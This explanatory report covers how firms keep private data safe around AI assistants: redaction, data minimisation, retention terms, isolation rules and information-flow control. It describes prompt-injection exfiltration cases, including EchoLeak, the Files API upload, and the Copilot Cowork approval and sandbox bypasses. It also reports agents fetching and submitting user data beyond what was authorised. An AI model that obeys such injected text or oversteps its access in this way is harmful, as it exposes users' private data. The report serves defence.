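A sales manager may have permission to read customers' bank details, although the assistant rarely needs them to answer a question. Permission checks still let the details into the context, where a hidden instruction can expose them. The firm can prevent this by redacting the text, i.e. removing sensitive values before the model receives it. This also keeps them from the model's provider.

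### One customer letter

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to draft a reply to this letter:

> My order 4471 arrived damaged. Please refund £1,250 to account GB29 NWBK 6016 1331 9268 19. I find the phone difficult since my operation in March, so please call my daughter, Ruth Adeyemi, on 0113 496 0182. I play the organ at St Mary's on Sundays, but any other day is fine. Helena Moss

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, describe a design that searches such a text in three ways. The firm's records already show who sent the letter, so the software looks for Helena Moss's full name and each part of it. Regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a piece of text, find values with a fixed format, such as the account and phone numbers. A small model trained to recognise names finds Ruth Adeyemi, who isn't in the firm's records. The software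 then replaces each value with a numbered placeholder:

> My order 4471 arrived damaged. Please refund £1,250 to account [ACCOUNT_1]. I find the phone difficult since my operation in March, so please call my daughter, [PERSON_1], on [PHONE_1]. I play the organ at St Mary's on Sundays, but any other day is fine. [PERSON_2]

The numbers in the placeholders let the model tell the mother from the daughter, which it couldn't do if both names were replaced with "[REDACTED]". The model drafts a reply to [PERSON_2] that promises a refund to [ACCOUNT_1], and the software puts the real values back before the employee sees it.

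The list that links placeholders to real values has to stay outside the model. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) keeps it only in the program's working memory and discards it after each request. If the program crashes, nobody can put the real values back into the answer, but the researchers prefer that risk to storing every sensitive value in a file on disk.

A firm that searches its documents also has to decide when to redact them. If it redacts them before storing them, a search for "Helena Moss" finds nothing. Bodea and colleagues point out that a system that needs personal details to find the right passages can protect those details after retrieval instead. In that case, the store still holds the full text.

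### What the detector misses

Redaction protects only the values that the software finds. If a detector's recall, the share of sensitive values it finds, is *r*, then out of *N* values it misses

$$M = N \times (1 - r)$$

A detector with 99 percent recall misses 100 out of 10,000 names. If each letter contains nine sensitive values and the misses are independent, 8.6 percent of letters expose at least one. Nobody is likely to notice, because the model writes a normal reply whether or not a value was exposed.

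Detectors do worse on some kinds of names than on others, so their misses probably aren't independent. The software may miss the same customers' names in every letter.

Yashwant and colleagues tested their design on 100 invented résumés containing 900 sensitive values. Regular expressions and a search for the known name caught 88.9 percent of the values but missed the name of every reference. Adding a name-recognition model raised this to 100 percent and took about 13 milliseconds, compared with 9 seconds for a typical answer from the main model. But the résumés all had the same layout and the references had only five different names, so the result is weak evidence of how well the design would work on a firm's real correspondence.

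Harder tests give much lower figures. Agyemang and colleagues combined Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, with regular expressions, and the combination missed 12 percent of personal names and 80 percent of employee numbers, which have no standard format. *REDACT* (2026) reports that Presidio found only 7 percent of the most sensitive items in its benchmark. Uppala (2026) tested a detector that OpenAI released for this purpose in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, and *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) describes a competing one.

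| Detector | Text | Sensitive values found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions and known name | Invented résumés | 89% | Yashwant and colleagues |
| The same with a name-recognition model | Invented résumés | 100% | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Presidio and regular expressions | Personal names in invented documents | 88% | Agyemang and colleagues |
| Presidio and regular expressions | Employee numbers in invented documents | 20% | Agyemang and colleagues |
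| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Invented medical text | 82% | Uppala |
| GLiNER2-PII | Medical text | 68% | *GLiNER2-PII* |
| Presidio | Most sensitive items | 7% | *REDACT* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Most sensitive items | 77% | *REDACT* |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. *GLiNER2-PII* reports recall of 64 to 67 percent for OpenAI's detector on legal and medical text, whereas Uppala measured 81 to 82 percent. Tests also differ in what they count as sensitive. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found a benchmark that marked the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When they relabelled that benchmark under stricter definitions, 59 to 86 percent of the marked examples in five categories no longer counted.

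A firm can raise recall by flagging more text, but this also removes harmless words. On medical text, about two thirds of what OpenAI's detector flagged was not sensitive. Training a detector on the firm's own letters may work better. Uppala found that a smaller model outperformed OpenAI's detector after training on about 500 labelled examples of general English text, or about 1,000 of medical text.

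Large commercial models did best on the most sensitive items in *REDACT*, but using one to redact a letter means sending the provider the unredacted letter. *SurrogateShield* (2026) makes the same objection to the cloud redaction services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm that treats the provider as an adversary has to run the detector on its own machines.

### Identifying people from what remains

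A redaction tool that finds every name and number still leaves in details such as an operation in March and playing the organ at St Mary's. The church may have only one organist, and its website may name her.

Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) measured how easily models exploit such clues. They generated 822 interviews about work, each based on public information about a real person who had revealed their identity on Reddit. They removed direct identifiers, then told models to name the speaker using up to ten web searches. The five best configurations each identified 47.0 to 48.3 percent of the speakers.

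They then tried several defences on 143 interviews whose speakers at least one model had already identified. Masking any remaining named entities with Presidio reduced average accuracy only from 75.1 to 62.0 percent, and at least one of the 12 configurations still identified the speaker in 85.3 percent of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42 percent of the characters, because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period.

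A small model trained on records of earlier attacks was better at choosing which phrases to remove, and lowered accuracy to 35.1 percent by cutting 2.64 percent of the characters. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2 percent, but a firm can't answer a complaint if the software has changed the facts in it. Blocking web access doesn't fully solve the problem, since three open models identified 15 to 28 percent of the speakers in the full set from their training alone.

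Everyone in this study had put identifying information online, so the figures overstate the risk for a customer with little public presence. But an attacker with a stolen customer list wouldn't need the web. Agents are also good at matching other kinds of data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had agents match anonymous film ratings to people. With the least information per person, the agents identified 79.2 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method.

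The firm could have a local model rewrite the letter to remove such clues. This barely helped in Agyemang and colleagues' tests on text that identified people indirectly. Some part of the identifying phrase survived in 94 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for placeholders alone. Both figures are probably too high, because they count any four matching characters as a partial leak. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) reports more success with a system that rewrites the risky passages and tests each version against a simulated attacker before choosing one.

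### What redaction does to the answers

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, compared five models from 2024 on eleven benchmarks, with and without placeholders. Placeholders lowered average scores by 2.3 to 6.9 percentage points. But on the benchmark closest to a company assistant, where the model answers from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score dropped from 80 to 32 percent.

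Some of this loss is avoidable, because the software replaced far more than a firm would need to hide. In a question about eclipses, it replaced the words "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders. In a question about whether the euro had risen, it hid two exchange rates. A firm that redacts only its customers' details should lose less.

Numbered placeholders also worked better than replacing every value with the same generic mark. On one reasoning benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 70 percent with the placeholders and 52 percent with the generic mark. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the software can't restore a name in the answer once the generic mark has replaced it.

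Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much sensitive detail software could remove from each prompt without making the answer worse. When GPT-5 answered real user prompts, the software could remove 85.7 percent of the sensitive details and make another 8.6 percent vaguer. For a very small model, it could remove only 19.3 percent. Deußer and colleagues had found that redaction hurt the performance of their stronger models more, but their method replaced details whether or not the task needed them.

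Zhou and colleagues' search measures what a firm could leave out of a prompt, but it isn't a working safeguard because it needs the model's answer to the original prompt for comparison. When Zhou's team asked models to decide in advance what to remove, they tended to make details vaguer even when they could have deleted them.

A firm can also use realistic substitutes, such as replacing "Ruth Adeyemi" with another plausible name. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) found that these worked better than placeholders when other software had to recognise names in the text, but worse on a task that used the whole document. A firm would have to test both on its own work.

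### Passing on only what a task needs

In task-based minimisation, a separate component picks out the fields a task requires and passes only those to the assistant. For Helena Moss's refund, those are the order number, the amount and the account. The component leaves out her operation, her daughter and the organ, which removes the organist clue without anyone having to recognise it as a clue.

The design comes from Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, who built it for personal assistants that deal with outsiders on a user's behalf. It has two parts, each with its own model. The minimiser *M* receives the user's task *t* and all the user's data *U*, and selects

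$$U_{min} = M(t, U)$$

The other model talks to the outsider and has only the selected data. The outsider's messages never reach the minimiser, so they can't influence the selection. If the outsider asks for data that wasn't selected, the user can approve the request.

The researchers tested this with 20 fictional people, each with a 26-field profile, and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The attacker invented an emergency to justify a question, for example an alien invasion that the user could survive only by revealing their age. An ordinary agent using Gemini Ultra withheld 94 percent of the details it shouldn't share when the outsider simply asked, but only 45 percent under attack. AirGapAgent withheld 97 percent in both cases. With GPT-4, the ordinary agent withheld 31 percent under attack and AirGapAgent withheld 87 percent.

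The protection made the agent less useful. The share of appropriate questions that Gemini Ultra answered correctly fell from 99 to 89 percent, because the minimiser sometimes left out a field that the task needed. The protection also weakened when the minimiser knew only the general area of the task, such as "recommendations", with the average share of private details withheld falling from 97 to 69 percent. Employees often give assistants vague requests, and according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), working out what data a request in everyday language requires is still an open problem.

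AirGapAgent also assumes that the user's stored data is trustworthy. At the example firm, that data includes letters and emails from strangers, and a minimiser that reads them could follow an instruction in one. Choosing fields by name alone would be safer, because the minimiser would never read what outsiders have written in them.

Later systems apply the same idea at other points. *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that operate software through the screen. A program on the user's device removes sensitive items the task doesn't need, such as login codes and private notifications, before the screen's contents go to the model. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a program that trims the data in each tool call before the tool runs.

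However, giving an agent less data doesn't help if it can fetch the rest. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, gave web agents a summary with the details a task needed and had them fill in an online form, such as a request to return a purchase. The form also asked for something that wasn't in the summary. Instead of leaving the field blank, the agents often searched the user's account or files for it and then submitted other private information they found there. On average, about 37 percent of the information at risk leaked, although the form contained no hidden instruction.

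Telling the agents to use only authorised sources cut the share of tasks they finished to 30 percent, and they still disclosed too much in 77 percent of those. Software that checked each field just before submission removed over 96 percent of the unauthorised disclosures. AirGapAgent's second model wouldn't have disclosed too much, because it had no access to the full data. A firm that adopts this design therefore has to cut off the agent's other routes to the data.

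*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of protection coarse-grained because it doesn't follow the data after the agent receives it. Systems that track labels through an agent's work try to follow the data beyond that point.

### Contracts about what the provider keeps

Some of the data has to reach a model, and if a provider runs that model, the firm may want to limit how long the provider keeps the data. By default, OpenAI logs requests made through its programming interface and keeps the logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. If the example firm's 200 employees each caused ten requests a day, the logs could hold 60,000 of them at any time. A customer can apply for zero data retention, which keeps prompts and answers out of the logs, but OpenAI has to approve it.

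Such terms can change when a provider releases a new model. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a minimum retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on its own platform and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers with zero-retention arrangements had to turn retention on to use the new models. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, has a zero-retention setting, and AWS states that Bedrock blocks requests to models that require retention when this setting is on. Anthropic has since announced an option, available in phases from autumn 2026, to keep the retained data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

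A no-retention contract protects against people who get at the provider's records later, such as a thief, a dishonest employee or a court. The provider still processes readable text, so an intruder who is already inside its systems can read it. The contract also doesn't prevent one customer from receiving another's data on a shared server, as could happen at Asana. The customer usually can't check whether the provider keeps its promise.

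### Hardware that shields data during processing

Confidential computing replaces some of that trust with a technical check. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the operator's own software. The firm's program first requests a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code is running inside. If the statement matches the code the firm expects, the program sends the prompt. The answers are as good as before because the same model runs inside.

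According to Agyemang and colleagues, this protects against other customers on the same machine and against the cloud company's ordinary staff. It doesn't protect against a compromised hardware manufacturer or against side channels, in which an attacker infers data from signals such as timing. The signed statement shows only which code is running, and the hardware won't prevent that code from writing prompts to a log.

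Homomorphic encryption would go further, because the provider would calculate on encrypted text without decrypting it. But Agyemang and colleagues estimate that it is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary processing for all but small models. An answer that now takes five seconds would take between 14 hours and almost six days.

### Running the model in-house

A firm that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to a model provider. This keeps the data from the provider, its staff and anyone who breaks into the provider's systems, but the firm has to secure the server and its logs itself.

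A privately hosted model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, so a firm could keep only some requests in-house. Agyemang and colleagues had a small local model sort requests into simple ones, which it answered itself, and complex ones, which went to a commercial service. The local model kept 94 percent of the requests full of personal data, but 38 percent of those with company code. When placeholders and rewriting were used on the rest, 0.6 percent of the personal details left the machine in whole or in part, compared with 31.3 percent of the sensitive items in code. They didn't measure the quality of the answers, so it is unclear how many of the "simple" requests the small model handled well.

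Large open models are a smaller compromise than models that run on a laptop, but they need much more expensive hardware. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best configurations in Wen and Li's tests, though those tests measured how well models identify people, which is only one kind of work.

| Arrangement | Whom it stops | What stays exposed | Effect on a hidden instruction in an email |
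|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Provider, and thieves who get prompts or logs | Missed values and identifying phrases | Keeps redacted values from the model, but restoration can release them |
| Task-based minimisation | Outsiders who deal with the agent | Fields that the task needs | Limits the loss to those fields, if the agent can't fetch others |
| No-retention contract | People who later get at the provider's records | Text during processing | None |
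| Confidential computing | Cloud staff and other customers on the machine | Data that the code inside logs or sends, and hardware flaws | None |
| Model on the firm's machines | Provider and anyone who breaches it | Data on the firm's own server and in its logs | None |

### Hidden instructions on a private server

Moving the assistant to the firm's own server doesn't stop an attack like EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email makes the model put data, such as a customer's bank details, into an image address. Blocking that server's internet access wouldn't help either, because the employee's browser requests the image.

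Placeholders may not prevent this theft if the software replaces every matching placeholder when it restores real values in the finished answer. The model has only [ACCOUNT_1] to put into the image address, but the software may replace it with the real account number, which the browser will then send to the outsider.

The software should therefore restore values only in the text the employee reads, never in links or image addresses. Tool calls need similar care, because a payment tool must receive the real account number to refund Helena Moss. Ordinary software can fill in the number after checking that the call goes to the payment system and that the account belongs to her.

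## Keeping untrusted text, private data and outbound channels apart

An outsider's email can steal a customer's bank details only if the assistant reads the email, has access to the details and can send them somewhere the outsider can see. Willison (2025) calls this combination of private data, outside text and a way to send data out "the lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises people who combine tools themselves never to give one assistant all three. Without all three, a hidden instruction can still mislead the assistant, but it can't steal data.

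Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from April 2023 to February 2025, in products such as ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the outbound channel. That channel is often the easiest of the three conditions to remove, because an office assistant that can't read mail or company files is of little use. But a vendor can do this only for its own product. A company that connects tools from several makers through MCP may combine all three conditions without any of the makers knowing. An email account can supply all three by itself, since it holds private messages, receives text from strangers and sends mail.

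Models still follow hidden instructions often enough to make this separation worthwhile. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, an average of 19.6 percent of injection attempts succeeded. The highest rate was 41.9 percent, for a small Gemini model. Several of the models tested are small or old, so the best current models would probably resist more attempts.

### Three rules and the tasks they allow

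Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes altering a record, so the rule also covers attacks in which an outsider gets the assistant to replace a supplier's bank details, even though no data leaves the firm. A task that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check.

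David C recommends a different rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This has the same effect as extending Bhatt and colleagues' rule for conversations to the author of every text in the context, so a single email from a stranger limits the assistant to public information.

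The table applies the rules to tasks at the example firm, assuming that nobody approves the individual steps.

| Task | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Dropping privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the head of personnel what an employee earns | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summarise a morning's mail from 20 outside senders | Allowed if the summary can't send data out | Same | Impossible in one session |
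| Check a supplier's invoice against the firm's order | Allowed if the answer can't send data out | Same, if the assistant changes nothing | Allowed for orders that supplier may see |
| Email a customer the status of their order | Impossible | Impossible | Allowed for that customer's own order |
| Change a supplier's bank details because an email asks for it | Allowed if no data can leave | Impossible | Impossible, unless suppliers may edit their own entries |

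Willison's and Meta's rules permit the invoice check as long as the assistant can only display its result as plain text, whereas strictly separating outside text from internal data would forbid it. A hidden instruction in the invoice could still make the assistant report a false match, and Meta says its rule doesn't deal with false answers.

Dropping privileges is the only rule that allows an automatic reply to a customer, because the customer is entitled to the information anyway. This works only if the firm can confirm who wrote the email, and a sender's address alone is weak evidence. The rule is also the strictest about summaries, because none of the 20 senders may read the others' mail, so the assistant would have to summarise each message in a separate session.

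All three rules also require the firm to know who wrote each text, including the customers' own words in its database.

### When to close the way out

Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, an agent could research a question on the web without access to internal systems, then permanently turn off external communication before accessing those systems.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security for agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text. A separate program, the monitor, allows or refuses each tool call. The paper compares such an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent.

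This definition does not count intended disclosures as leaks. Suppose an employee lets the assistant send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing new, because the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting. It would be a leak if the instruction also made the assistant send a password reset code.

In one of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up the user's account number, then reads an email and summarises it. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. If the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent opens the email, the call fails. Dongol proves, with software checking each step, that this works for every plan, provided the monitor withdraws all the tools an injection could call, does so no later than when the agent first reads outside text, and never restores them.

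Even if the outbound channel is closed after the agent reads the email and before it looks up anything secret, data can still leak. The agent may already hold private data from earlier, which an injected call can send out before the channel closes. Meta's switch from the web to internal systems is therefore safe only if the session starts with nothing private in it. The user's own request may be private, for example if a manager asks the assistant to research a competitor that the firm secretly plans to buy. A malicious web page could make the assistant leak that request before the switch.

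The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the attacker sees which messages leave but not when. It doesn't cover agents that choose each step as they go, as many office assistants do, or attacks that misuse a tool without leaking anything. An agent can't reply to an email it has read if the monitor has withdrawn its sending tool. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses every call would count as perfectly secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its work.

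### Asking a person to approve

Human approval lets an assistant do tasks that the Rule of Two would otherwise forbid, but people tend to approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted about 93 percent of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each request as they saw more. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks people would miss.

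What a person approves also matters. If approval covers whatever email the assistant sends next, an injected instruction can make the assistant use that approval to send a different email. Dongol shows that approving the exact contents prevents this leak, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a private value matches the approved text.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't show. They consider review a small burden on a desktop computer, where the user expected the action anyway, but much harder with a voice assistant.

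### A separate model for outside text

Another approach, which Willison proposed in 2023, is to let one model read outside text and a different one use the tools. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the firm's price list to the address given in a customer's email. A privileged model receives the request and plans the work, but never sees the email. It delegates finding the address to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program called the orchestrator stores the result under a label such as CUSTOMER_ADDRESS. The privileged model then requests an email to CUSTOMER_ADDRESS, and the orchestrator fills in the real address when it sends the message.

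A hidden instruction in the email can't make the assistant search for salaries, because only the privileged model can start a search. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the customer's. The assistant would then send the attachment to the attacker, which does little harm if it is a public price list but more if it is a contract.

The quarantined model can also leak any other data it receives. If the privileged model gives it an email and internal notes so it can draft a reply, instructions in the email can make it hide the notes in the draft. The firm should therefore give the quarantined model only the outsider's text, which means it can't write replies that use internal data.

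Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such patterns. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the assistant gives up |
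|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing through retrieved text | Requests not on the list, and any summary of the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the contents or recipients of a planned email | Steps that depend on what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that can't be split by document |
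| Two models | A model without tools reads outside text for one with tools | Falsify the values it returns | Plans that depend on the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which calls tools and quarantined models | Change the text that the program handles | Steps the program didn't provide for |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search, or arrive with its results | Answers that depend on details of the request |

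Map-reduce gives good protection for tasks that suit it. If the firm wants to find this month's invoices and send them to its accountants, one model can examine each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still be misclassified and sent to the accountants, but an attacker could achieve the same result by writing an invoice.

Context minimisation deals with instructions in the user's own message, including those in text pasted from elsewhere. Most of the other patterns treat the user's message as trustworthy, so they don't help when an employee copies a supplier's email into the chat.

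Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would usually lose little usefulness if its plan were fixed in advance, because a stranger's text should rarely decide which actions it takes. That seems right for telling colleagues about a holiday. But one of their examples is a request to answer an email with whatever information its sender wants. The sender then legitimately decides what the assistant looks for, and a fixed plan of searching the mailbox and sending a reply doesn't limit which information the reply contains.

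Dividing the data can limit the damage in such cases. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts a separate sub-agent for each customer, with access only to that customer's records. An email from one customer could then expose only that customer's records. Systems such as CaMeL, which implements the code-then-execute pattern, go further and track where each value came from.

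### Why permitted addresses become relays

Companies often try to prevent data leaks by allowing the assistant, or the sandbox in which it runs code, to contact only servers on an approved list. But the list restricts only where a request is sent, and the server that receives it may pass the data on. Some services fetch other addresses on request, as Teams did in EchoLeak and Bing did in ReLeak. Others store data in whatever account is specified in the request.

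In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described an attack that used Anthropic's file storage. A malicious document made Claude write private data to a file and upload it through the Files API, a service that lets programs store files with Anthropic. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to an Anthropic address, but Claude used the attacker's access key, so the file went to the attacker's account. PromptArmor later used the same route to take files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, even though Cowork's isolated environment blocked most other network access.

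According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic fixed this with a proxy, a program that checks outgoing requests. The proxy accepts only the key issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks settings that could make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address. Permitting a whole domain gives access to every function on it, including any the provider adds later, so permitting only particular operations and accounts is safer where the software allows it.

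A sandbox that doesn't need network access shouldn't have it. A company also has to check which parts of an agent run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers only the commands Claude Code runs on the command line. Its file-editing tools and MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so restricting the sandbox's network access doesn't restrict an MCP server that connects to the company's email.

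Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leave it. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside server. Forkast reports that the attack worked in 24 of 25 retries. Claude had little reason for suspicion, because the prompt came from the user. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, or blocking its access to that server, would have prevented the leak regardless of the agent's judgement.

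### Two ways out of Copilot Cowork

In 2026, PromptArmor got data out of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in two ways, bypassing its approval step in one case and its sandbox in the other. Copilot Cowork is a different product from Claude Cowork, although it can run on Claude models.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that bypassed Cowork's approval step. Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but Cowork didn't ask when the recipient was the user. To exploit this exception, the researchers uploaded a Skill, a package of extra instructions, in which five of the 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, Cowork collected download links that open files without a login and put them into the addresses of images in a Teams message to the user. When the user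 opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files.

The attack worked in all five trials. The automatic setting switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller, less capable model. Opus 4.7 alone searched more thoroughly and so exposed more documents. Administrators can block downloads from a SharePoint site or for files with a particular sensitivity label, which stops Cowork from getting download links. But employees can then view the files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

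The other attack got past Cowork's sandbox, which was supposed to keep code from contacting untrusted servers. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user asks Cowork to check a contract against a proposal, using a Skill the user found online. A Skill can include up to 20 additional files, and one of the files in this Skill is a malicious script. The script produces a genuine report on the two documents, so the user gets the expected result.

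The script couldn't contact the attacker's server directly, but a file-synchronisation service outside the sandbox would fetch any address that code inside requested. The script used this service to collect commands from the attacker, ran them in the sandbox and sent back the results. The attacker could list the user's Outlook messages and read a whole email thread about a business deal. SharePoint files, connected plugins and chat history were also within reach.

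Pressing the stop button ended the agent's current turn but not the attack, because programs already running in the background of the sandbox continued. An employee who noticed something odd and pressed the button could reasonably have thought the danger was over.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August. Until then, a company applying Willison's rule would have seen that the network was blocked and concluded that Cowork's sandbox could not send data out. The rule is reliable only if the company knows every service that can send requests on the agent's behalf.

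### Switching off whole features

OpenAI offers a restricted setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who can't check all these connections themselves. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The company first aimed it at a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most people don't need it.

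ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode mainly blocks outbound channels. ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so no live request with private data in its URL can leave OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT also can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, and may not show images in ordinary answers. Agent mode and deep research, a feature that compiles long reports from many sources, are disabled.

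Injected instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file, and can still distort its answers. The mode also has gaps that a company needs to know about:

- In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps. Administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow.
- It doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own setting for permitted addresses.
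- On personal accounts and business accounts without central management, users can turn it off for a single chat. A hidden instruction could presumably make ChatGPT ask them to do so.

OpenAI considers it less risky to let an app read data than to let it write, because an attacker may be able to see what it writes. It advises administrators to allow writing only where they are confident that nobody untrusted can see the result. The example firm could let the assistant read its personnel system but not edit a project page that outside contractors can open.

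OpenAI says the mode substantially reduces the risk of theft but doesn't guarantee that data can't leave. Neither the announcement nor the help page gives measured attack success rates with the mode on and off, so a company can't tell how large the reduction is. The restrictions would probably suit the head of personnel, who seldom needs the live web to handle sick notes and salaries. A buyer who compares suppliers' current prices online would get outdated results and might soon turn the mode off.

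## Tracking confidential data through an agent

Information-flow control is more selective than turning off an assistant's outbound channels, which blocks harmless messages along with dangerous ones. Software outside the model labels the data an agent handles, assigns a label to whatever the agent produces from that data, and checks the labels before every tool call. It can then let the agent email a price list to a customer in one session and block the same email tool from sending a salary in another.

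### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which records who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have influenced it. In the simplest scheme, data are either public or confidential, and either trusted or untrusted. The example firm's salary list is confidential and trusted, while a stranger's web page is public and untrusted.

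When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter value of each label, so a summary of a confidential salary list and an untrusted web page is both confidential and untrusted. The software has to treat every input as having affected the output, because a language model mixes its inputs and the output doesn't show which ones it used.

The confidentiality label can also be a set of people. If one source has readers $R_1$ and trust level $t_1$, and another has $R_2$ and $t_2$, the label of anything made from both is

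$$(R_1, t_1) \sqcup (R_2, t_2) = (R_1 \cap R_2,\ \min(t_1, t_2))$$

where "untrusted" counts as lower than "trusted". Only people who may read both sources may read the result. Mathematicians call such a set of labels a lattice: for any two labels, there is a least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Combining labels never loosens them, and the order in which the agent reads its sources makes no difference to the final label.

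*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks that use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced the tool call is trusted. It may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

### A personnel file and an outside email

Suppose the head of personnel asks the assistant to look up an employee's sick leave and deal with an email that seems to come from the firm's insurer. Only the head of personnel and a deputy may read the employee's file. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the employee's medical notes to its sender.

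| Step | Who may read the context | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The head of personnel makes the request | Anyone | Yes |
| The agent reads the personnel file | Head of personnel and deputy | Yes |
| The agent reads the email | Head of personnel | No |
| The model requests a message to the sender | Head of personnel | No |

The third step removes the deputy from the list of permitted readers because only the sender and the head of personnel may read the email. The software then refuses to send the message, even if nobody has recognised the hidden instruction, both because the email's sender isn't on that list and because an outsider's text may have influenced the request.

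Each check also works without the other. If the agent had read only the email, a reply would pass the confidentiality check because the sender already knows what the email contains, but the reply would fail the integrity check. If the agent had read only the personnel file, it could send a summary to the deputy but not to the insurer. Costa and colleagues note that the confidentiality check alone doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent, but it prevents data from reaching anyone not permitted to read it.

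After reading both, the agent can't even send the deputy a harmless reminder.

### CaMeL

The integrity check would make an assistant nearly useless if reading one email barred it from acting for the rest of the session. CaMeL avoids this with the two-model design, which keeps outside text away from the planning model. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains how CaMeL adds information-flow control to this design.

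Suppose the head of personnel asks the assistant to send the firm's sick-pay rules to the contact named in the insurer's email. The planning model turns this request into a short program, and the quarantined model supplies the address when the program needs it.

An attacker could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, software checks these records against that tool's policy. The policy for sending email might require every recipient to be an authorised reader of the attachment, which would stop a sick note going to an outsider. It might also require the address to come from a trusted source, which would block this request too.

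Such policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't. But somebody has to write them for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on every policy being correct and complete.

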